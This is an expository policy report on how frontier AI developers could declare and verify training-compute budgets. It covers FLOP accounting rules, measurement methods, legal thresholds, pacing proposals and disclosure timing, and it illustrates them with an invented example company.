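# Verifying declared training-compute budgets for frontier AI developers

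## What a declared training-compute budget is

A declared training-compute budget is a figure that an AI developer publishes before training a model, stating how much computation it plans to use. Afterwards, the developer can publish a second figure for the amount it used. It may exceed the budget or change it during training without breaking any rule. The developers in question are the few "frontier" companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the largest and most capable models. As of late 2026, no complete scheme of this kind seems to be in operation, but several laws refer to amounts of training compute, and researchers and policy groups have proposed disclosures that could be used to build one.

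### Counting operations

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train the model.

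This total is a number of operations, but it is easily confused with a speed because chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, the chip's rating is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. That figure assumes the chip works at its full rating all week, but in a real training run chips spend some time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs. The share of the theoretical maximum that a run achieves is called its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the same A100 would perform about 7.5×10^19 FLOP in the week.

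Large developers also use several kinds of chip at once, so a plain count of chips would mean little. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests converting the counts into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed.

Now take an invented company, Developer A, which plans a training project for early 2027 on 1.5 million H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the plan comes to

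1,500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2×10^27 FLOP.

Developer A declares 5.1×10^27. The small difference arises because Nvidia's rating for the H100, at the numerical precision usually used for training, is slightly under 10^15. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that, as of November 2026, Chinese companies could use rented clusters totaling roughly 1.2 million H100s for their most advanced models. Developer A would devote rather more than that to a single project.

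Every factor in the multiplication is a forecast. If utilisation turns out to be 35%, the same chips over the same 100 days will yield about 4.5×10^27 FLOP, and Developer A will miss its declared figure even though its plans haven't changed.

### Why anyone measures it

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention, although governments and rivals care about what a model can do and compute is only an input to that. Their main reason is that researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and the errors it makes. More compute means fewer errors and, as a rule, more capability, including capability for harm. A developer who uses less compute to avoid a rule will generally end up with a weaker model, which makes the measure hard to game. Since the cost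 of compute rises in proportion to the amount used, a rule based on it also spares small firms and universities.

Two other properties on their list matter most for a declaration. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can also check the amount without learning how the model works. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a small number of companies have computing power on this scale, so a verifier would have few companies to check.

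The case has weaknesses, most of which Heim and Koessler concede. Some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, and some trained with much less may be quite dangerous. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Algorithms also get better. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. On that estimate, 5.1×10^27 FLOP spent in the middle of 2028 would achieve as much as four times that amount spent in early 2027. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and not as the sole basis for deciding what safety measures they need.

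They are also relaxed about exactly how compute is measured, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. This is reasonable for a filter but less so for a declared budget, which people will compare with a later report and with outside estimates. A 30% accounting difference hardly matters if the only question is whether Developer A has passed 10^26 FLOP, but it matters a great deal in judging whether Developer A kept to its plan. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and people dispute which activities to include in the total.

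### Budget, report, threshold, limit

The literature uses "limit" and "threshold" inconsistently. Heim and Koessler introduce compute thresholds as "limits", although the thresholds they describe don't prohibit anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses "FLOP thresholds" for amounts that developers would not be allowed to exceed.

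Developer A's 5.1×10^27 FLOP, published before the run, is a declared budget. The figure it gives after the run is its reported use. Both are the company's own statements about itself, and either can be wrong because of dishonesty or bad bookkeeping. A threshold, by contrast, comes from a legislature or regulator and applies to all developers. A developer that crosses it may continue training but takes on additional duties. A binding limit also comes from outside the company, but a developer that reaches it must stop training.

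The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that amount is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). According to Heim and Koessler, its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

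Most American thresholds have been set at 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of ongoing and *planned* work on models above that threshold, which is perhaps the closest American rules have come to requiring a compute declaration. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The law applies to anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, though Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

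Developer A's machines would perform about 6×10^20 FLOP every second. At that rate the project would pass the European threshold in under five hours and the Californian one in just under two days, with 98 days still to run. A project a twentieth of the size would also pass both, so the thresholds don't distinguish between the two projects, whereas declared budgets would.

Binding limits exist only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. Under such a treaty, Developer A's budget could be judged legal or illegal, whereas under a scheme of non-binding declarations it could be judged only on its accuracy.

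### What a figure without force is for

If Developer A publishes 5.1×10^27 and then spends 8×10^27, it has broken nothing. One may fairly ask what the exercise achieves.

A developer might declare a budget partly because of its rivals. The companies face something like a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation. Suppose that Developer A and a competitor would each prefer to go more slowly if the other did too. If each suspects the other of secretly preparing an enormous run, each does best to prepare one of its own, and they race although neither wanted to. A believable figure from Developer A would let the competitor plan around that figure instead of its suspicions. It could also have the opposite effect, since a competitor that had guessed 3×10^27 might order more chips if the declared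 figure were higher. The argument depends largely on the competitor believing the figure, and an announcement alone is not enough to make it believable.

If a developer declares its compute budget before starting a 100-day run, officials learn more than three months ahead that a model of a certain scale is coming, and they can arrange testing or ask questions while the answers can still affect something. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a rule with a similar purpose, under which large developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government on how far they have automated AI research. Confidential filing protects trade secrets but does not reassure competitors, who never see the file, so the choice between public and confidential declaration depends on which of these purposes matters more.

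The last purpose of a declaration is to make changes of plan visible. If Developer A decides partway through a training run to double its length, outsiders may never hear of it without a declaration. If it has declared a budget, it can either publish a revised figure, which will lead people to ask why, or say nothing and later report using twice the budget. If it under-reports its use instead, it has made a specific false statement that employees, chip suppliers and auditors can contradict. Letting developers revise a figure without penalty may weaken the scheme, but it also gives them less reason to conceal that the figure is out of date.

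### From verifiable claims to "Pacing the Frontier"

The underlying idea goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). AI companies were then publishing ethical principles that outsiders could not check, and the paper called instead for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence could support or undermine. Research papers often reported how much compute a model had taken, but there was no common method for measuring it, so even a developer who wanted to be open could not give a figure comparable with anyone else's. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that at least one company account for the compute of a single project in great detail, to see whether the practice could spread. It also pointed out that an auditor who knew how much computing power an organisation had could detect unreported work by noticing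 that this capacity exceeded the organisation's reported use.

They did not advocate comprehensive reporting by everybody, and they thought it unclear who should see the results, given commercial secrecy. They also warned that nobody may check a claim even when it can be verified, and that powerful companies may face no consequences when a claim proves false. Their proposal dealt with compute already spent, so declaring a budget in advance goes a step further than they proposed.

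*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, notes that OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Developers have since become less open, and the paper presents new disclosures as a way to re-establish the earlier norm.

The prospect of AI systems doing AI research, with each generation helping to build the next, changed the discussion. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In this debate, pacing means deliberately slowing or steering the arrival of more capable systems. The signatories wrote that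 the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They said they wanted collective tools because each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (passage reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

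The letter did not specify what the tools should be, and its supporters do not agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning ahead to panicking. In September, the sponsors of frontier-AI laws in New York, Illinois and California were more definite, calling on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework at once and to let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

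### Before limits, or instead of them

Some who want limits think disclosure has to come first. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction by obeying it on the computers inspectors can see and doing the forbidden work on others. A restriction therefore achieves little until inspectors have an account of how much compute the company has and what all of it is doing. Larsen and Dean also put disclosure before a cap, and expect that lawmakers could write rules faster around a process companies had already tried. This is a good argument for *verified* disclosure of a company's whole compute allocation, but it gives less support to an unaudited figure for one training project, which is at most a first step towards such disclosure.

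Others favour disclosure because they doubt that limits are wise. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, especially if governments regulate badly, so they look for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appeared. Transparency is first on their list. California's legislature moved in this direction after Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, is described in a State Assembly analysis as taking a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

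Competition law provides a more practical motive. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact among rival laboratories to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company that independently publishes its own budget, with no agreed maximum, faces less legal risk, though probably still some, because antitrust authorities can also scrutinize competitors that announce their plans to one another.

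## Deciding which compute the budget counts

Suppose Developer A's internal plan for its early-2027 project lists five uses of compute. In units of 10^27 FLOP, the company expects to use 3.0 for pre-training, 1.2 for reinforcement learning, 0.9 for generating synthetic data, 0.6 for versions of the model that it will abandon and 1.8 for small experiments. The running totals are 3.0, 4.2, 5.1, 5.7 and 7.5, and a reasonable person could call any of these the model's training compute. Developer A declares 5.1, which is the sum of the first three items.

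If Developer A publishes 5.1 without saying which lines it added, nobody can check the figure. If it later reports 5.7, it may have used 12% more compute than planned, or it may have kept to its plan and included the abandoned versions only the second time. It could also use 0.9 more than planned on pre-training, leave the synthetic data out of the total, and still report 5.1. Even an auditor with full access to the company's computers could not say whether either report was correct. Developer A therefore has to set a counting rule before it declares its budget and apply the same rule when it reports.

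### Three sets of rules

Nobody seems to have written a counting rule for declared budgets, but three documents give one for compute thresholds. The oldest is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of May 2024 on measuring training compute. The Forum, an association of large AI companies, favors counting the operations that account for what the finished model can do.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute towards the thresholds in the AI Act. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

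Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry more about cheating. They would count everything a developer expends on a project unless there is a specific reason to exempt it. They argue that the Forum's recommendations would let companies keep regulators from seeing large parts of their work. They object to four in particular: letting the calculation method depend on context, counting only models trained as a single unit, leaving out repeated computation, and leaving out discarded branches.

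### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

All three count pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous dataset. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which would put Developer A's total at 3.0. They pointed out in 2024 that the scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, not to the compute used in later training. Later training also used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. And since developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, someone would have to measure the added compute each time.

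Training after pre-training is no longer always small enough to leave out of the budget. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Developer A plans to use 40% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Heim also co-wrote this later study, which recommends counting every computation that directly updates the final model's parameters.

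In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the attempts as training compute because they depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training a different model.

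The European Commission's general rule also covers the attempts, but it lets a developer exclude the compute used to train a separate "reward model" to grade them. If that training accounts for 0.2 of Developer A's 1.2, the developer's total falls to 4.9. The Frontier Model Forum does not mention reinforcement learning by name, although it would be odd to exclude work that changes the final model. It recommends that a developer who makes several variants of one pre-trained model report only the best one in any six-month period. If Developer A made three variants, at 1.2 each, it would use 6.6 on pre-training and reinforcement learning together and report 4.2.

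As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that American rules count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They estimate that at around that level, fine-tuning begins to make a statistically significant difference to performance, of about 2%. A cut-off like this suits a threshold better than a budget, because a small increase in fine-tuning can cause a large jump in the reported total. A developer that used 3.0 units of compute for pre-training would report 3.0 if it used 0.44 for fine-tuning, but 3.46 if it used 0.46.

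### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including material the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly available, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

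Under that exemption, Developer A could take 0.9 off its total just by publishing its synthetic data. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the preceding six months.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could be used to train other models, arguing that such data is like any other dataset. That argument is fair for estimating how capable a model is likely to be, but less convincing for a budget, because generating the data would occupy Developer A's whole cluster for about 18 of its 100 days.

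A developer can also replace synthetic data with material written by people, which costs a lot of money but uses almost no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for money and for compute. A fall in this line of a declaration does not necessarily mean a less ambitious model.

Distillation raises a related problem because a model trained to imitate another, called the teacher, needs much less compute to become capable than if it had learned alone. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way. A regulator applying the full tenfold allowance might treat a student model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP like an ordinary model trained with 5×10^27 FLOP.

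The European Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher model, although it would count private text that the teacher generates for the student as synthetic data. Casper and colleagues do count the teacher's training compute, and they give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million. V3 had learned partly from R1, but the reported figure excluded the cost of training R1. This shows how a narrow count can mislead, but the example concerns money, and it is not evidence that any company has used the Forum's rules to hide compute.

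If each student's budget includes the teacher's compute, a developer who trains one teacher and three students and declares a budget for each of the four would count the teacher's compute four times. It would be clearer to give the teacher's compute a separate line and say which other declarations include it.

### Abandoned branches

Developers often try several versions of a model and drop most of them. The Frontier Model Forum does not count the compute spent on dropped versions, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues reply that training several models and choosing the best is a way of developing a model. Under the Forum's rule, a company that trained five candidates with 0.6 units of compute each could keep one and report 0.6 units, though it had spent 3.0.

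The European Commission does not mention abandoned branches. It exempts compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which probably covers Developer A's 0.6. However, under its reasoning about synthetic data, 90 rejected samples count because the developer needed them to find the best ten, so four rejected candidates should arguably count as well. If a developer merges or averages the parameters of several models, the Commission clearly counts the compute behind all of them.

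Declared budgets raise a further difficulty because nobody knows in advance which branches will fail. Suppose Developer A uses 1.0 on pre-training, discovers a fault and starts again from scratch. If abandoned work doesn't count, it can still report 5.1, although its chips have performed 6.1. Developer A would not be lying, but the public would not learn that the project took about a fifth more compute than planned. This seems a strong reason to report abandoned work, at least on a separate line.

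### Repeated computation

Training on a piece of data involves a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed.

For each parameter and each token (a word or fragment of a word), the forward pass takes roughly two operations and the backward pass four. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, the total rises from six to eight, and Developer A's chips would perform 4.0 units of compute to complete pre-training that counts as 3.0.

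The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude the repeated operations, the Forum because they save memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues call the exclusion a loophole and prefer to count every operation the hardware performs. The Forum has the better argument about capability, since a developer doesn't improve the model by repeating work it could have avoided. But the exclusion makes the count harder to check, because someone who sees only that the chips performed 4.0 units of work must take the developer's word that 1.0 was repetition.

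### Small experiments and safety work

Small experiments, at 1.8, are the largest disputed item in Developer A's plan. The European Commission excludes exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods, as well as failed experiments in generating data. The Frontier Model Forum does not discuss experiments, but its reason for excluding discarded branches applies to them too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research is a grey area, because a company's projects are never wholly separate from one another. An experiment in 2026 may improve three later models, and any division of its compute among them will be somewhat arbitrary. They propose an itemised report in which the developer justifies its choices. Auditors who can see the records would then sort the experiments by purpose.

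Casper and colleagues also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for national-security dangers or training it to refuse criminal requests, so that the count does not discourage such work. A developer would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable. The European Commission also exempts testing, but it says developers should count any compute that changes a model's parameters, so training a model to refuse requests would count.

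### Models built on another developer's model

A developer can also start from a model that someone else trained. Suppose it downloads an open model that took 2.0 units of compute to train, then trains it further with 1.0 units of its own. Casper and colleagues would count only the 1.0 units. They note that it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and that anyone else could have downloaded it too.

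The European Commission generally counts the compute used to produce existing parameters that a developer builds into its model, which would make the total 3.0. Under a separate test, the second company takes on legal duties for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here the company passes that mark at about 0.67. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for the most capable class of models.

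The Frontier Model Forum counts all the compute when a developer combines several trained models and trains the result further, but it does not address the case of a single borrowed model. A declaration could avoid the dispute by naming the borrowed model and listing the new compute separately.

### Developer A's total under each rule set

The table shows how the three rule sets apply to Developer A's plan, assuming that the synthetic data is private and that the 1.2 for reinforcement learning includes no separate reward model.

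| Item | Planned (10^27 FLOP) | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data | 0.9 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned branches | 0.6 | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Small experiments | 1.8 | Probably not | No | Unclear |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **4.2 or 5.1** | **5.1** | **5.7 to 7.5** |

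Developer A's declared figure therefore matches the total under the European Commission's rules and under the more inclusive reading of the Forum's. It is at least 0.6 too low under the principles of Casper and colleagues. If the company had also used 2.0 to train a teacher model, the total would still be 5.1 under the Commission's rules, but at least 7.7 under Casper and colleagues' principles.

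### Two ways of measuring

Once a developer has settled what to count, it can measure the amount in either of two ways. One is to work from the model's design. For a common type of language model, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the six operations are those of the forward and backward passes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would take 3.0×10^27 FLOP, which is Developer A's figure for pre-training. Some designs use only part of the model for each token, and then P should be the number of parameters in use.

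The factor of six applies only to training. Generating text takes just a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter per token. If a model of the same size produced Developer A's synthetic data, 0.9 would be enough to generate 90 trillion tokens, including the rejected ones. Mistakenly applying the training formula to those tokens would give 2.7.

The other method starts from the hardware, and is the multiplication behind Developer A's declared figure:

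C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their maximum speed and U is their utilisation. The European Commission takes the H100's maximum as 989 trillion operations per second. Developer A's plan amounts to 3.6 billion chip-hours.

Outsiders can check the hardware figure more easily, because chip-hours show up in rental bills and electricity use, while parameter and token counts are trade secrets. Its weakness is that it depends on utilisation, which a developer usually calculates by counting operations from the model's design and dividing by what the chips could have done at full speed. If Developer A does this, its two estimates will agree automatically, so their agreement will be little evidence that either is correct.

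The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but generally considers the first more precise. It describes the second as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak operations and does not mention utilisation. Taken literally, that formula would give Developer A a total of 12.8. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 5.1 and 7.1, the mean would be about 6.0. In a declaration, the two figures would be more useful than the mean, because a large gap between them is a reason to ask questions.

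### How much approximation to allow

The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it gives, partly because some developers must estimate their compute before training ends. The developer must document its assumptions. The 30% margin is wide compared with the amounts of compute in dispute. If Developer A forgot to count its synthetic data and reported 4.2, the true figure of 5.1 would still be within 30% of the reported one.

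The Frontier Model Forum allows simplifications that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some minor operations in the model's design. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless a regulator asked for it. That allowance works for checking whether a developer has crossed a threshold, but 20% of Developer A's budget is about 1.0×10^27 FLOP, or 100 times the European threshold. For declarations, it would make sense to accept something like the Commission's margin before the run, when utilisation is still a guess, and to ask for something closer to the Forum's 5% afterwards.

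### Number formats and different chips

Chips calculate faster but less precisely when they store numbers with fewer binary digits (bits). An H100, for example, can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission count every operation equally, regardless of number format. The Forum does so because it considers capability to depend mainly on the number of operations, although it acknowledges that the underlying workload may differ.

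Counting all operations equally, whatever their number format, is simple, but the choice of format can then greatly change the total. If Developer A moved all its work from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and kept utilisation at 40%, the same chips would perform about 10.3×10^27 FLOP in the same 100 days. This would double its declared budget, but the resulting model would not necessarily be as good as one trained with twice the compute using 16-bit numbers.

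The number format also affects how many H100-equivalents other chips count as. If Developer A owns 500,000 H100s and 400,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers, it has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the newer chips are four times as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers, the same chips count as 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

For a cluster with several types of chip, the European Commission tells developers to average the chips' maximum speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation. Since newer chips may be less reliable or harder to use fully, it is safer to calculate the compute for each type separately and add the results.

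### What the declaration must state

A scheme could simply adopt one of the three rule sets, but developers would then have to settle the unclear cases for themselves. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues recommend is more useful, even in a short form. If Developer A publishes all five lines of its plan and marks the three that make up its 5.1, a reader who prefers another rule can work out the corresponding total. A company that considers the full breakdown too revealing should at least state these choices:

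- The project and the period that the figure covers, including whether later updates to the model count. The European Commission treats a developer's own later work on a model as part of the same model.
- The activities included and excluded, with a separate decision on each of the disputed items, and the treatment of work that the developer abandons partway through.
- Any teacher model, or any model from another developer, that the project relies on, and whether the figure includes the compute behind it.
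- The method of measurement, the expected margin of error, and whether the utilisation figure includes repeated computation.
- The number format, the types of chip, and the speed assumed for each of them.
- A promise to use the same rule in the later report or, if the rule has to change, to recalculate the original budget under the new one.

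## Writing and publishing the declaration

Developer A now has a counting rule and a total. Before publishing them, it has to decide which dates the total covers, how precisely to state it, when to release it, and who may see the details behind it.

Large developers have already made a related promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assessing the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" and to being open about how they do so. They made an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but said they would still share it with trusted bodies, such as their home governments.

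*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could disclose under these commitments before a run begins. The list includes the expected start and end dates, the expected compute in FLOP and a description of the training data. It also goes beyond a compute declaration to cover the capabilities the company expects, its security measures, the location and ownership of its computers, and the people who will test the model. Belfield thinks this would add little work, because a company about to start such an expensive run already has all this information.

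The items are also more useful together, because readers can check whether they are consistent. Belfield suggests this check, since scaling laws connect compute, data and expected capability. If Developer A declared 5.1×10^27 FLOP and a ten-day run, it would need about 15 million H100-equivalents, and people would question whether it had that many.

### A run, a project or a quarter

A declaration for a single training run is easy to understand, but a developer can divide its work into runs as it likes. Developer A could call its reinforcement learning a second run and leave it out of the first declaration. A declaration for a calendar period avoids this problem because all the work falls in one period or another.

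In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed a reporting rule for companies that train AI models or acquire computing clusters above certain sizes. They would notify the Bureau every quarter, and companies with nothing to report would have to affirm that, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The affirmation is worth copying because, without it, a developer could hide a training run by publishing nothing and would not have made a false statement.

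The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule came out of Executive Order 14110, which told the department to gather information under the Defense Production Act (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024). The rule was still a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order two months later, and the rule does not seem to have taken effect. Under both the order and the rule, companies would have reported to the government, so competitors and independent researchers would not have had a figure to check.

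Quarterly figures also split projects that run across quarters. If Developer A trains from 1 February to 11 May 2027, about 3.0×10^27 FLOP falls in the first quarter and 2.1×10^27 in the second. A reader would see two moderate totals instead of one large project, and those totals would include any other projects the company had under way. It makes more sense for Developer A to declare the whole project and give its dates.

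Declaring a budget is harder if a developer never stops training. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may update their models continuously, with no clear start or finish. They suggest that such a developer notify regulators when it commits to a programme that it expects to pass the legal threshold within a set time. Each declaration could similarly cover a fixed period, perhaps six months. The European Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release. That rule is sensible for a duty to keep managing risks, but a budget defined that way would have no end date, so there would be no final figure to compare it with.

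### One figure or a range

A single figure is easy to compare with a later report, but Developer A cannot be sure of hitting it. Suppose the company thinks the project could last 90 to 110 days, with utilisation between 35% and 45%. It would use 4.0×10^27 FLOP if both are at the low end and 6.3×10^27 FLOP if both are at the high end.

Utilisation and duration are unlikely to both be at the same extreme of their ranges. If the company gives each range an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the two errors are independent, it can combine the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Utilisation could be off by 12.5% and duration by 10%, which gives a combined error of 16%. The 80% range for the total is then 4.3 to 5.9×10^27 FLOP.

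In practice the errors may not be independent. If the chips run more slowly than planned, Developer A will probably train for longer to process the same data. At 35% utilisation, 5.1×10^27 FLOP would take about 114 days. The company would then use the amount of compute it declared but miss its end date. A developer that has fixed the size of its model and dataset should therefore give a narrower range for compute and a wider one for the date.

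Developer A should publish the probability it assigns to its chosen range, because a miss means little unless people know how confident the company was. It should also keep the central figure. A declaration of "between 1 and 10×10^27 FLOP" would almost certainly prove correct but tell people very little.

### When to publish

Erben and colleagues set out what a developer is likely to know at each stage:

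| Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| 3–12 months | The most compute it could have available, and a rough idea of the model |
| 1–3 months | The model's design and the approximate amount of data |
| 2–6 weeks | Results from small test runs, which give a better estimate of compute |
| Up to 2 weeks | The final configuration and the resources committed to it |

They recommend notifying regulators at the last of these stages, when the estimate is fairly reliable and the developer has not yet spent most of the compute. These times are approximate, because elsewhere in the same study they say the decision on resources comes three to four weeks before training. They also recommend a fuller notice when training ends and another when the model is final.

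The notification required by Article 52 of the EU AI Act is probably the nearest thing in force to a declared budget, though developers do not have to publish it. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Companies allocate compute before they start pre-training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total by then. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the developer made it. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission said it would start enforcing it with fines a year later.

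The declaration should come before the first activity that counts towards the total. Developer A plans to start by generating synthetic data, which will take about 18 days. If it waited until just before pre-training to publish, it would already have used 0.9×10^27 of the 5.1×10^27 FLOP it was declaring. Developer A therefore publishes on 18 January, two weeks before the project starts.

### Who sees which details

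Belfield is clearest about security, suggesting that a company could say publicly whether it considers its protection good enough and give the details only to governments. He would also restrict the exact location of the computers if publishing it made an attack more likely, although he expects it to become increasingly obvious where companies train their largest models. He sets out the commercial costs and public benefits of publishing dates, compute and data but does not say which are greater, so a developer has to judge for itself.

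The EU divides access more exactly in its *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act. Developers complete the form when they put a model on the market, so it lists the compute they report having used, not a budget. The Commission's AI Office can obtain the compute figure to two significant figures. National authorities can obtain only its order of magnitude, and companies that build products on the model get no figure. For Developer A, the AI Office would see 5.1×10^27 and a national authority would see 10^27, the same as for a project one-fifth the size.

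However, national authorities can also obtain the energy used in training, to two significant figures. An official who knew which chips Developer A used could calculate roughly how long they had run, and so estimate the compute much more closely than the rounded compute figure allows. Anyone who rounds one entry for secrecy therefore has to check whether it can be estimated from the others.

Under the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers provide these figures to authorities only on request, and the recipients must keep them confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

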